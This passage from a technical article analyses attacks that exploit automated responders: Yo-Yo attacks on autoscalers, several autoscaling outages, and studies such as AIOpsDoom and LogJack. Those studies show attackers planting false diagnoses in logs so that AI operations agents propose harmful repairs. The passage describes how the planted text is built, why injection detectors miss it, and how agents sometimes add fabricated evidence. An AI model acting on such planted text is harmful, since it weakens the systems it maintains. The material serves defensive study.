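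The other defences against Log4Shell carry over to AI agents more easily, because they limited what could happen after the text was interpreted. Blocking outgoing connections kept a vulnerable server from fetching the attacker's code, and the restrictions in Red Hat's product kept the library from running it. An operator can limit which addresses an agent may contact and which commands it may run, though an agent that repairs servers needs some of the powers an attacker would want.

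## Autoscaling driven by traffic an attacker creates

Giving a responder only numbers protects it from planted text, but outsiders can often change the numbers. An autoscaler is software that rents more servers when a website is busy and releases them when traffic falls. It relies on measurements of load, and anyone can add to the load by sending requests. The monitor reports the added load correctly, and the website's owner pays for servers that no customer needs.

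### How an autoscaler sets the number of machines

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs many copies of a program, called pods, across a group of machines. According to its official documentation, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler checks the load every 15 seconds and calculates how many pods to run:

new number of pods = current number × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

If 4 pods are using 90 percent of their processor allowance and the target is 60 percent, the autoscaler calculates a new count of 6 pods. It ignores differences of up to 10 percent from the target.

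The Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler adds pods immediately but removes them more slowly. By default, it keeps the highest number of pods it has calculated in the past 5 minutes. Without this delay, a fluctuating load would make it remove pods and start them again moments later, which is called flapping. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* describes a similar precaution, which blocks removals until newly added machines have finished warming up.

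The formula does not depend on who sent the requests. AWS has recommended autoscaling as a defence against distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which an attacker floods a site with traffic from many computers. With enough extra servers the site keeps working, and the attack only raises the bill. Researchers call an attack meant to raise the bill "economic denial of sustainability" or "denial of wallet", though *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) uses "denial of wallet" only for attacks on cloud functions, small programs whose owners pay for each use. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) points out that ordinary security monitoring often misses such attacks because the site stays up and responds quickly.

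### The Yo-Yo attack

*DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) shows that an attacker can slow the site down as well as raise the bill, with less traffic than a steady flood. In the paper's "Yo-Yo attack", the attacker sends a burst of requests until the autoscaler has added machines, stops until it has removed them, then starts again. The site is slow at the start of every burst because the new machines aren't ready. Once they are ready, the attacker stops, and the owner pays for idle machines until the autoscaler removes them.

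Sides had set out the model in a master's thesis under the name Cohen Gadol, *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (2016). It uses four quantities:

- Economic damage is the average number of extra machines during the attack, divided by the normal number.
- Performance damage is the average extra load on each machine, divided by the normal load.
- Cost is the attacker's traffic as a multiple of normal traffic, times the share of the time the attacker spends sending it.
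- Potency is damage divided by cost.

The thesis applies these measures to a medium-sized online shop with 10 machines and 10,000 requests a minute. The attacker adds 20,000 requests a minute, twice the normal traffic, for 3 minutes of each 6-minute cycle. The autoscaler waits 1 minute before it reacts, and machines take 2 minutes to start or shut down. The shop pays for 20 extra machines for 5 of the 6 minutes, because billing begins when a machine starts up. The economic damage is therefore 2 × 5/6, or 1.67. The performance damage and the cost of the attack are both 2 × 3/6, or 1.

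The Yo-Yo attack uses half as much traffic as a steady flood of the same strength but does 83 percent as much economic damage. It also keeps slowing the site down, whereas the steady flood causes little slowdown after the first few minutes.

These figures assume the autoscaler adds all the machines it needs at once. If it adds them one at a time, the economic damage falls to about 1 and the performance damage to about 0.3. But adding 20 machines would then take an hour, which is far too slow for a genuine rush of customers.

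The attacker also has to know when to start and stop, and can work this out from the site's response times. Cohen Gadol sent test requests and assumed that machines were still starting up while answers took more than a second. To check whether the autoscaler had removed the machines, Cohen Gadol sent a burst too small to trigger scaling and measured the delay. In a trial on Amazon's cloud, the attacker sent 40 requests a second to a site that normally received 10. The number of machines and the response times rose and fell much as the model predicted.

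An attacker who only wants to increase the victim's bill can send short bursts of traffic just often enough to stop the autoscaler from removing machines. In the thesis's example, this keeps all 20 extra machines running and takes half the traffic of a steady flood.

It is unclear how often anyone does this on purpose. Administrators told Cohen Gadol that attacks often came in waves, but Cohen Gadol did not know whether the attackers had timed the waves to exploit autoscaling. Attackers have another reason to attack in waves, because it lets them switch the same hijacked computers between several targets.

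### The attack on Kubernetes

Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, found that Kubernetes resists the slowdown from the attack but not the cost. Pods start in under 30 seconds, faster than whole machines. But when the existing machines are full, Kubernetes has to rent more, which took about 2 minutes in their tests. After the bursts, it waited 5 minutes before removing pods and another 10 before removing the idle machines.

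They ran a simple web server on a 4-machine Kubernetes cluster in Google's cloud and launched a Yo-Yo attack on it, sending 20 times its normal traffic for 10 minutes in every 30. The cluster grew to 32 machines. They then tried a steady flood, and repeated the Yo-Yo attack on virtual machines without Kubernetes.

| Attack | Cost to attacker | Economic damage | Average response time, normal = 1 | Economic potency |
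|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flood, Kubernetes | 20 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Yo-Yo, Kubernetes | 6.7 | 5 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Yo-Yo, virtual machines | 6.7 | 5 | 1.66 | 0.75 |

For the same amount of traffic, the Yo-Yo attack did about twice as much economic damage as the flood. The flood still produced the larger total bill, so an attacker with plenty of traffic would not need the Yo-Yo method to run up costs. The test page also needed heavy processing for every request, and a site that mostly serves stored copies of its pages would need far more requests to reach the same load.

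An attacker can also exploit services that scale at different speeds. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler (2023) attacked a cloud function that scaled up almost at once but wrote to a database that took about 7 minutes to scale up and at least 22 to scale down. The attacker was active only 30 percent of the time, yet the database cost about as much as under a steady flood. Some requests also failed because the functions ran before the database could accept their writes, and those runs still cost money.

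### The arithmetic of amplification

Amplification is the harm a response does relative to the attacker's effort. Potency is one measure of it, but counting minutes is simpler, as in the following illustrative example.

Suppose a burst of attack traffic lasts 10 minutes. The autoscaler adds machines 2 minutes after the burst begins and removes them 20 minutes after it ends. The owner pays for the extra machines for 8 minutes during the burst and 20 minutes afterwards, or 28 minutes in total. The amplification is 2.8 minutes of extra machines per minute of attack. For a long, steady flood, the amplification would be close to 1.

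The table shows what happens if the owner changes the waiting period, assuming that the attacker starts again as soon as the machines are gone and that the site is slow for the first 2 minutes of each burst.

| Wait before removal | Paid minutes per burst | Amplification | Slow minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 18 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 28 | 2.8 | 4 |
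| 60 minutes | 68 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

A shorter wait makes each burst cheaper for the owner but leaves the site slow more often. The same trade-off applies to ordinary peaks. Slack, a workplace messaging service, has a small peak every half hour, when automatic reminders go out, according to *Slack's Outage on January 4th 2021*. With a 5-minute wait, an autoscaler could remove machines after each of these peaks and have to start them again for the next.

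The attacker can also change the length of the burst. With a 20-minute wait, a 3-minute burst makes the owner run extra machines for 21 minutes, an amplification of 7. A burst shorter than 2 minutes adds no machines.

An attack with high amplification can still cause only a small loss. If the attack adds 20 machines that cost 10 cents an hour each, a 10-minute burst costs the owner 93 cents. Repeating it every half hour for 30 days costs about $1,340. A site 100 times as large would lose about $134,000, but the attacker would need roughly 100 times the traffic.

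### Caps and detectors

The simplest protection is to cap the number of machines. If the shop in the thesis sets a limit of 15, it never pays for more than 5 extra machines, but during a burst each machine has to handle 2,000 requests a minute instead of the usual 1,000. A genuine rush of customers would have the same effect. Cohen Gadol concluded that owners have to choose between a high bill and a slow site, and that autoscaling alone can't replace a service that filters out attack traffic.

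Some newer defences combine filtering with scaling. *SPARK* (2026) presents a tool that adds capacity only for traffic it classifies as legitimate. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes a system that diverts requests resembling an attacker's scan to decoy pods that don't scale. During an attack, the system also lowers the maximum number of real pods, at first from 5 to 1. This limits the bill, but an outsider can trigger this automated response too. Someone who imitates a scan could leave the site's customers with a single pod.

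Ben David and Bremler-Barr proposed to detect the Yo-Yo attack by its effect on the whole system. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on response times, processor load, and the numbers of pods and machines. It classified about 94 percent of their test samples correctly. All the data came from their own experiments. The normal samples had steady traffic of at most 7 times the base level, while the attacks came in bursts of 15 to 30 times that level, so the test didn't show whether the detector could distinguish an attack from the start of a popular ticket sale. The detector also needs at least three full cycles of data. In the main test a cycle lasted 30 minutes, so the owner would have been paying for 90 minutes before the detector could raise an alarm.

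Bremler-Barr and Czeizler propose adding random delays to the site's responses during an attack. The delays make it harder for the attacker to tell when machines have started or stopped, but they also slow the site for customers.

### Reddit in 2016 and Slack in 2021

Automated scaling can do serious damage without an attacker. On 11 August 2016, an autoscaler at the discussion website Reddit removed about a third of the site's servers. Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, explained how this happened in a talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

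Each server ran a small program that registered it in ZooKeeper, a shared directory of working machines. If a server was missing from the directory, the autoscaler treated it as failed and replaced it. Engineers switched the autoscaler off while they moved the servers to a new directory, but Puppet, a tool that regularly resets machines to their intended settings, switched it back on. The autoscaler was still reading the old directory, so it shut down the servers that had already moved.

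According to the slides of the talk, *Reddit's Architecture* (2017), Reddit lost hundreds of servers, including many caches, which keep frequently used data in memory. The replacement caches started empty, so requests for that data went to the databases, which could not handle them all. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and did not run normally until about three hours after the outage began.

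Slack's outage on 4 January 2021 began when a network hub run by AWS became overloaded and started losing data. Slack's web servers spent more time waiting for replies, so their processors had less to do. Low processor use normally means low demand, so the autoscaler removed servers. This disconnected engineers who had logged in to some of those servers to look for the fault.

The autoscaler also measured load by the share of worker threads in use (each thread handles one request at a time). This share rose sharply as more requests waited for replies, and the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. The internal service that set up each new server had to do so over the same faulty network, and the service ran out of resources. Most of the new servers could not start work but still counted towards the autoscaler's maximum. Engineers had to remove them without their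 usual dashboards, which the network fault had also disabled. Slack was working again, though slowly, by about 9:15 and was back to normal by 10:40.

At Reddit, the autoscaler had outdated information. At Slack, the measurements were accurate, as they are in a Yo-Yo attack, but the rule wrongly equated idle processors with low demand. This suggests that if a site scales on processor use alone, an attacker could cause it to remove servers by making them wait, for example by overloading a database they depend on. Kubernetes reduces this risk when an administrator sets several measures of load. Its autoscaler uses whichever measure gives the highest number of pods, and it doesn't remove any pods if one of the measures is unavailable.

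### Four sources of amplification

A response that affects more machines can do more harm, but it raises amplification only if the attacker's effort doesn't grow in proportion. In the Yo-Yo model, the number of extra machines grows in proportion to the attacker's traffic, so a larger burst does more harm but doesn't improve the ratio of harm to effort. A rule that adds a fixed number of machines can improve that ratio. Bremler-Barr and Czeizler describe one that adds 3 machines when processor use stays above 80 percent for 2 minutes. If a site has one machine already at 78 percent, a little extra traffic is enough to quadruple the number of machines. At Reddit, restarting one program removed hundreds of servers.

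A single trigger does more harm the longer the response lasts, whether that is the waiting period in autoscaling or the week-long ban on a blocked address. Some harm also outlasts the response. Reddit could start new cache servers within minutes, but refilling them took longer.

The responder's privileges determine how much harm it can do to each machine. An autoscaler that can only add machines can cost its owner money, but one that can also remove them can take the site down. Reddit's autoscaler had control of the cache servers so that it could replace broken ones, although it never needed to change their number. Williams concluded that Reddit should use separate tools to manage servers that hold data and servers that don't.

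In a feedback loop, responses cause new alerts, so the harm keeps growing after the attacker stops. If each response triggers half of another on average, the total is 2 responses for every one the attacker sets off (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). If each triggers 0.9 of another, the total is 10. If each triggers one or more, the process continues until a resource runs out or a person stops it.

Reddit had an outage of this kind in early 2016. The site stored a map of the replies in each discussion and requested a repair whenever it found the map inconsistent. During a major news event, engineers gave one very busy discussion its own processing queue. New comments then overtook older ones still waiting in the main queue, which left the map inconsistent, and every page view triggered another repair request. These requests filled the queue system's memory, and nobody could vote, comment or post until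 engineers restarted it. Reddit now limits the length of each queue.

A larger case occurred on 20 October 2025, during a long AWS outage in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, its load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, began using new machines that had not yet received their network settings. Health checks on these machines alternately failed and succeeded, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. This increased the load on the health checker and delayed its checks, which caused the system to remove still more capacity, some of it healthy. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

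AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a case. Reddit built a similar limit into its next autoscaler, which won't act on too many servers at once. Operators can place the same kind of limit on an AI agent. The limit keeps more of the service running while engineers find the cause, though it doesn't prevent a feedback loop.

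## Planted error messages and AI agents that repair servers

Unlike an autoscaler, which can only change the number of machines, an operations agent can install software, change settings or undo an update, and it decides which to do partly by reading text that visitors wrote. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could use that text to choose the repair. They built AIOpsDoom, a program that attacks a website through its public pages, and ran it against agents in a laboratory. In about 90 percent of 180 trials, the agent proposed the harmful repair that the attacker wanted. The study was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Bilal and colleagues describe the study as a direct test of manipulated telemetry, and note that much of the other evidence on attacks against operations agents comes from other kinds of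 AI agents.

Earlier research examined attacks on automated defenders that learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), Molina-Markham and colleagues described an attacker who uses hijacked machines inside a network to create misleading observations, so that the defender learns behavior that helps the attacker. Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) studied attackers who alter the logs and alerts that such a defender receives. In both cases, the attacker already controls part of the network.

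AIOpsDoom needs only the access of an ordinary visitor or user. The attacker doesn't know which agent or model the site uses, or whether a person approves its repairs. The attack can work on any site that has an operations agent, has a public interface, and records some of what visitors send.

### How AIOpsDoom plants a diagnosis

The attacker first scans the server from outside to learn which programs it runs and, often, their versions. A crawler then browses the site and lists the requests that accept input, such as those for logging in, searching, or adding an item to a shopping cart.

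Next, a program called a fuzzer sends malformed versions of these requests to provoke errors. Developers usually log the input that caused an error, as the online shop did with the postcode. The fuzzer puts the attacker's text into form fields, cookies and the browser name, usually one field at a time. It also adds fields the site doesn't expect and requests pages that don't exist, with the text in the page address. The attacker can't see the logs, so the fuzzer tries every field it can find.

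Agents often read only the most recent log entries, so the fuzzer shuffles its requests to give each kind a chance of being among the latest. It also labels the text as a hint or a solution.

On many sites, the faulty requests that plant the text in the logs also set off the alert that starts the agent. If the agent responds to support tickets instead, the attacker may be able to submit one about a broken page. If it inspects the system on a schedule, the attacker can leave the text in the logs and wait for the next inspection.

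The planted text contains a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system. Pasquini and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write it. They gave the model the scan results, the alert they expected to trigger and the repair they wanted, and asked for explanations that connected them.

They call this technique "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In AIOpsDoom, the attacker supplies the shortcut, an answer that lets the agent finish without investigating further. The name fits loosely, because the agents believed a false report and nobody was training or scoring them while they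 worked.

An attack that plants a false explanation of an error is harder to prevent than one that gives the agent orders. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, but an operations agent has to draw conclusions from that data, and a false explanation looks like the evidence it needs to find.

### The attack on SocialNet

SocialNet is a test application that imitates a social network and consists of more than twenty small services. The researchers set an alert to fire when more than 100 requests failed within 60 seconds, counting internal errors and requests for missing pages, which return status code 404.

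AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests, which produced 29 tainted records. One request asked to follow another user but gave the planted text instead of a username. The web server logged an error that this user was not registered, with the whole text in place of the name. According to the text, the web server's outdated support for encryption was causing the 404 errors, and the recommended fix was an upgrade from a particular package source. A package source is a server from which a computer downloads and installs programs, so whoever controls it can supply malicious ones.

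The failed requests triggered the alert, which started an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent checked network errors, lost data and memory use, then read the web server's log. The extended version of the paper includes the agent's notes from a similar run. Before reading the log, the agent had found nothing unusual in the metrics and planned to look for error messages in several services. After reading it, the agent noted that it had the cause and a suggested repair, so it would submit its report next. It recommended adding the attacker's package source and upgrading the web server.

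The planted explanation doesn't make technical sense. A browser and a server agree on encryption before the browser asks for a page, so if encryption fails, the browser can't receive a 404 error. In another run, the agent noticed this problem and invented the explanation that failed encryption had kept the server from recognising the page addresses. The repair advice also appeared in a username, which an engineer might have questioned.

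### Results of the 180 trials

The researchers used AIOpsLab, a set of test applications, faults and agents that Microsoft proposed for evaluating operations agents. They attacked a hotel booking site, an online shop for astronomy equipment, and SocialNet. They tested two agents, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Each agent ran on either GPT-4o (2024) or GPT-4.1 (April 2025).

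The attacker wanted one of three repairs: adding a malicious package source, installing a program version with known security flaws, or switching the site's health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections. The researchers ran each of the resulting 36 combinations five times. The table shows how often the agent proposed the attacker's repair, out of 15 runs per cell.

| Application | ReAct, GPT-4o | Flash, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4.1 | Flash, GPT-4.1 | Total |
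|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 58 of 60 |
| Astronomy shop | 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 55 of 60 |
| Hotel booking | 13 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 49 of 60 |
| All | 43 of 45 | 43 of 45 | 39 of 45 | 37 of 45 | 162 of 180 |

Flash with GPT-4.1 resisted best, but still proposed the harmful repair in 82 percent of its runs. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced agents are safer. However, most of the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o comes from the hotel site, where GPT-4.1 accepted the planted diagnosis in 21 of 30 runs and GPT-4o in 28. On the other two applications combined, GPT-4.1 accepted it in 55 of 60 runs and GPT-4o in 58.

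On the hotel site, the attacker could plant text only in page addresses, which appeared in traces. Addresses can't contain spaces or some punctuation, so software replaced these with codes, which garbled the planted sentences. GPT-4.1 seems to have been better at ignoring garbled text, but not much better at rejecting a false diagnosis in easily readable text.

The paper's figures for the hotel site are slightly inconsistent. The text gives a success rate of 82 percent, which matches the table's 49 of 60 runs, but a chart in the conference version shows 13 failures, which would mean 47 of 60, or 78 percent. The run-by-run results in the extended version support the higher figure. With 13 failures, the overall success rate would be 89 percent instead of 90. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a blog post by Koetzle and Pasquini for the company behind the research, gives an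 overall rate of 89.2 percent. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

The same chart shows why 20 attacks failed. In 9, the text never reached the agent, and in 7 the agent ignored it, at least in part. The agent recognised an attack in only 4.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final report recommended the attacker's repair. Another model, o4-mini, judged this, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand. The trials did not test whether an attacker could break in after the agent chose that repair.

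One of the repairs would probably have done little harm. On SocialNet, the planted text recommended a "downgrade" to version 1.25.3 of nginx, a widely used web server. SocialNet was running OpenResty 1.15.8.1, which is built on nginx 1.15.8, so the downgrade would have installed a newer version. The agents still recommended it in all 20 runs. They had tools to look up the installed version but evidently didn't check the advice against it.

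The applications also had no real faults during the trials, so the agent had little evidence for any explanation other than the planted one. In a real outage, the agent would find evidence of the actual fault, which might make the false explanation less convincing.

The kind of alert made little difference. When the researchers used an alert triggered by more than 30 failed logins in 60 seconds, Flash with GPT-4.1 proposed the harmful repair in all 10 runs. The same agent proposed it in 11 of 15 runs when it inspected the applications without any alert.

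Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated an attack in which an agent went beyond diagnosing a problem and changed the system. A web request planted text in the telemetry of a coffee shop's website, and an agent with permission to change the site's Kubernetes cluster applied a harmful configuration. The demonstration does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

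### Ordinary prompt injections and detectors

To test how much the wording mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections from the internet. Some told the model to ignore its previous instructions, and others asked it to play a character without ethical limits. Each ended with the same harmful repair. The researchers used SocialNet, ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest combination for an attacker, and turned off the model's external safeguards.

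None of these attacks succeeded. The agent identified the log entries as malicious in 54 percent of the runs and usually ignored them in the rest. When it recognised the attack, it also proposed suitable countermeasures.

The comparison shows that an agent that resists crude commands can still accept a false diagnosis. A better-disguised command might have worked, though, because several of the standard texts were about novels or role-playing games and would look out of place in any server log. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about commands in general.

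The researchers also tested three programs that look for prompt injections in a model's input. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, flagged 15 percent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. A typical prompt injection is meant to replace the model's task, whereas a false diagnosis appears to help with it. Detectors are also trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks quite different from log entries.

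Even a detector that catches 15 percent of the planted text could be useful, because the attacker plants the text in many records and one reliable warning may be enough to stop the agent. Its usefulness depends on whether it catches some of the text in most attacks or all of it in a few.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models as of December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a study that directly repeats the test on newer ones. The closest is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which tested eight models in April 2026. Shah placed 32 attack texts in cloud logs and similar records, then asked each model to investigate. The models could issue commands, but the test software recorded them without running them.

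The planted texts contained explicit commands, most disguised as ordinary repair instructions. The table gives the share of attack runs in which a model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, the share in which it issued any dangerous command, and how often it issued one when the records were harmless.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless records |
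|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 attempts, but it issued some other dangerous command in about a fifth of them. It issued no dangerous commands when given harmless records, which suggests that the attack text still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so its rate under attack is weak evidence that the attack had an effect.

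Both studies tested GPT-4o. It proposed the attacker's repair in 96 percent of the AIOpsDoom trials but ran the planted command in only 52.5 percent of LogJack's. LogJack used different texts and a stricter test of success, so a model that rarely ran the planted commands there might still do considerably worse against AIOpsDoom.

Telling the models to report their findings without making repairs reduced how often they ran planted commands to below 2 percent of attempts for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30 percent. This is a useful precaution if a person makes the repairs, but a model can still recommend a bad one.

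LogJack's results on detectors agree with those of Pasquini and colleagues. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 1 of the 32 texts and Google's Model Armor caught none, though both caught the same texts when they were presented outside the log format. Shah reported this to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover ways around its safety filters.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, found that a model's response also depends on where the text appears. They tested coding agents, which write and test software, and assumed that the attacker controlled a service the agent had to work with. They placed identical text in a document, a log, or the service's reply to the agent's request. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the planted action in 8.9 percent of runs with the document, 35.6 percent with the log and 93.3 percent with the reply. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5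 were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 percent.

The middle figures are the most relevant here, because an outsider attacking an ordinary website can write in its logs but doesn't control its services. Fu and colleagues also found that commercial coding agents often resisted text with explicit commands, but that rewriting it as diagnostic advice restored much of the attack's success. This fits with AIOpsDoom's finding that false diagnoses were effective.

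Some safeguards work against some planted text. Eye Security, a security company, showed that outsiders could write to the logs of OpenClaw, an AI agent that reads its own logs to solve problems. In Eye Security's test, OpenClaw's safeguards detected the injection and raised an alert.

Success rates from such tests also need checking. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a benchmark that had given one model an attack success rate of 62.8 percent, and corrected the rate to zero. The model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and refused each time to follow it. Another fault removed 91 percent of the attack texts before the agent could see them, but the benchmark still counted each as a trial, which can make a model look safer than it is.

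Even a low success rate may be enough for a patient attacker, who can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.8 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to react to the same text in the same way, and each failure gives the site's operators another chance to notice. But an attacker still has a reasonable chance against the later models in LogJack, except Claude Sonnet 4.6, though stronger models have come out since.

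### True details in a false diagnosis

Many companies rely on an engineer to approve repairs, but an agent can make that engineer's task harder by adding details the attacker didn't supply. In the SocialNet example, the attacker planted only a claim that the web server was outdated. The agent looked up the exact version, 1.15.8.1, and included it in its report. In other runs, agents named the affected services or mentioned a recent restart.

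Pasquini and colleagues argue that such details make a false diagnosis more believable to a human reviewer. The reviewer can quickly confirm that the version number is correct, which makes the agent appear to have investigated carefully, but the version number is not evidence that encryption caused the errors.

The researchers also say that the added details are not publicly available, which would make them more persuasive. But an attacker can learn the version number by scanning the server from outside, and the researchers' own attack text in the failed-login test contained the same number. This detail is persuasive because it is correct.

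The study didn't include human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many would have approved the repair. An engineer familiar with the web server might have rejected the explanation immediately, though perhaps not while handling an outage at three in the morning.

Agents can also add false details. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how language models diagnose faults in cloud systems, lists "fabricated evidence" among the models' errors, meaning that a model cites alerts, metrics, logs or traces it never received. A reviewer may therefore have to sort through true but irrelevant facts, invented details and the attacker's claim, all written in the same confident style.

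Showing the reviewer the original record behind each claim would help. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists a plausible cause without traceable telemetry among the ways operations agents fail. In the SocialNet example, the record behind the encryption claim was an error about an unregistered user whose name contained a diagnosis and a repair. Few engineers who saw that record would have trusted it, but the agent's report did not give the claim's source.

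Approval can give an attacker more power than the agent has. According to Microsoft's *security overview* for its Azure SRE Agent, when the agent lacks permission for an operation, it asks the user to approve it, then carries it out with that user's credentials, which Microsoft doesn't store afterwards. If a false diagnosis convinces a senior engineer to approve a harmful repair, the repair runs with the engineer's permissions, so restricting the agent's own permissions doesn't prevent it.

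### How AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield. It finds the fields that outsiders can write to and hides their contents from the agent, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

Before the agent goes into service, operators run AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer on their own system, with a harmless marker string in place of the attack text. AIOpsShield then searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including simple variations such as changes in capitalization, and treats any field that contains it as tainted. Operators can add pages that the crawler missed.

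AIOpsShield then needs a template for each kind of tainted record, to separate the outsider's text from the rest. If a record already consists of labelled fields, software can derive the template directly. For free-form log lines, a language model writes a regular expression. The model receives five copies of the line with different random characters in place of the marker, so that the expression will also match text that looks nothing like the marker. Software tests the expression on these lines and returns it to the model if it fails. The model also names each variable part, for example "username".

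Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks every record the agent requests. If a record matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label. In the SocialNet example, the agent would see that "User#12" was not registered but would not see the false diagnosis. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether fifty errors came from one user or from many. Engineers can still read the original records.

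The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 132 for the astronomy shop and 12 for the hotel site. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They also ran the Flash agent three times on each of 12 AIOpsLab tasks, without any attack. It completed 17 of the 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Does the defence depend on favourable conditions?

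AIOpsShield used AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer to look for tainted fields, and the repeated attacks used the same tools, so they were a weak test of whether AIOpsShield finds every such field. The result shows that replacing the text works where AIOpsShield has a template, but a different attacker might find a field that these tools miss.

Records that match no template reach the agent unchanged, so a single missing template may be enough for an attack. Some missing templates would be hard to find by sending requests and searching the telemetry soon afterwards. In the Log4Shell example, a billing system logged a customer's name long after the customer had entered it. Software updates can also introduce new error messages, so operators would need to repeat the setup regularly. The researchers point out that operators have an advantage over most attackers because they can read the site's source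 code.

Free-form log lines are another difficulty. Fail2ban and DenyHosts showed how hard it is to write patterns that handle hostile text, and here a language model writes them. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the patterns will work on all possible input, and they recommend that a person check them. They also accept that some records may have no structure that a pattern can capture.

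The claim that agents rarely need outsiders' text rests on the 36 runs without an attack. The tasks involved two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database account. Neither depends on what a visitor typed, so hiding visitors' text could hardly have made the tasks harder. The original input would matter most in the three of the 12 tasks that asked for an analysis of the cause. The agent failed all nine runs of these tasks even without AIOpsShield, so the test couldn't have detected any loss there. If a visitor's input caused the fault, as in the online shop's postcode crash, the agent would lose the main clue, though a repeated label could still show that the same value caused every failure.

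Hiding the text is also a problem when the fault is an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes AI agents that investigate break-ins, argues that the final report should include an attacker's text because it is evidence. It proposes that the software that links and scores events compare outsiders' text only in scrambled form, and that the model receive the text in a marked section that its instructions identify as data. The prototype does only part of this, and a test of whether the model would still act on the text remains to be done.

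*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a compromise in which programs record each event in fields with fixed types, such as numbers and known status codes, and store free text separately. The agent could diagnose many faults from the typed fields and request the text only when needed. This keeps free text out of the main record even where templates are missing, but developers have to change how their programs produce telemetry. The protection weakens when the agent reads the text, because only markers and warnings then separate it from the model's instructions.

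None of the repeated attacks was designed to get around AIOpsShield. An attacker who knew about it could search for fields without templates or stop using text altogether. AIOpsShield hides what visitors write but not the failures they cause, so an attacker can still trigger the alert and start the agent. If the errors begin just after a software update, for example, the agent might blame the update and undo it, which could bring back a security flaw the update had fixed.

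Bilal and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of telemetry and measuring independently before acting on a diagnosis. On SocialNet, one test connection could have shown whether encryption was working. Such a check would help even if the planted text reached the agent, without anyone first finding every tainted field. It is less useful when the attacker causes a real failure, because other measurements will confirm the failure.

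## Fake error reports and AI coding agents

AIOpsDoom had to provoke errors on a website and depended on the server recording the right part of each request. An attacker may not need to do this with an error tracker, a service that collects crash reports from a company's programs for developers to read, because some trackers accept complete reports from anyone. Developers now connect one popular tracker, Sentry, to coding agents and ask the agents to fix the errors it reports. These agents can run commands, often on the developer's own computer. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, which the company calls "agentjacking". Tenet sent false error reports, and agents in real organisations responded by downloading and running its code.

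### Why Sentry's key is public

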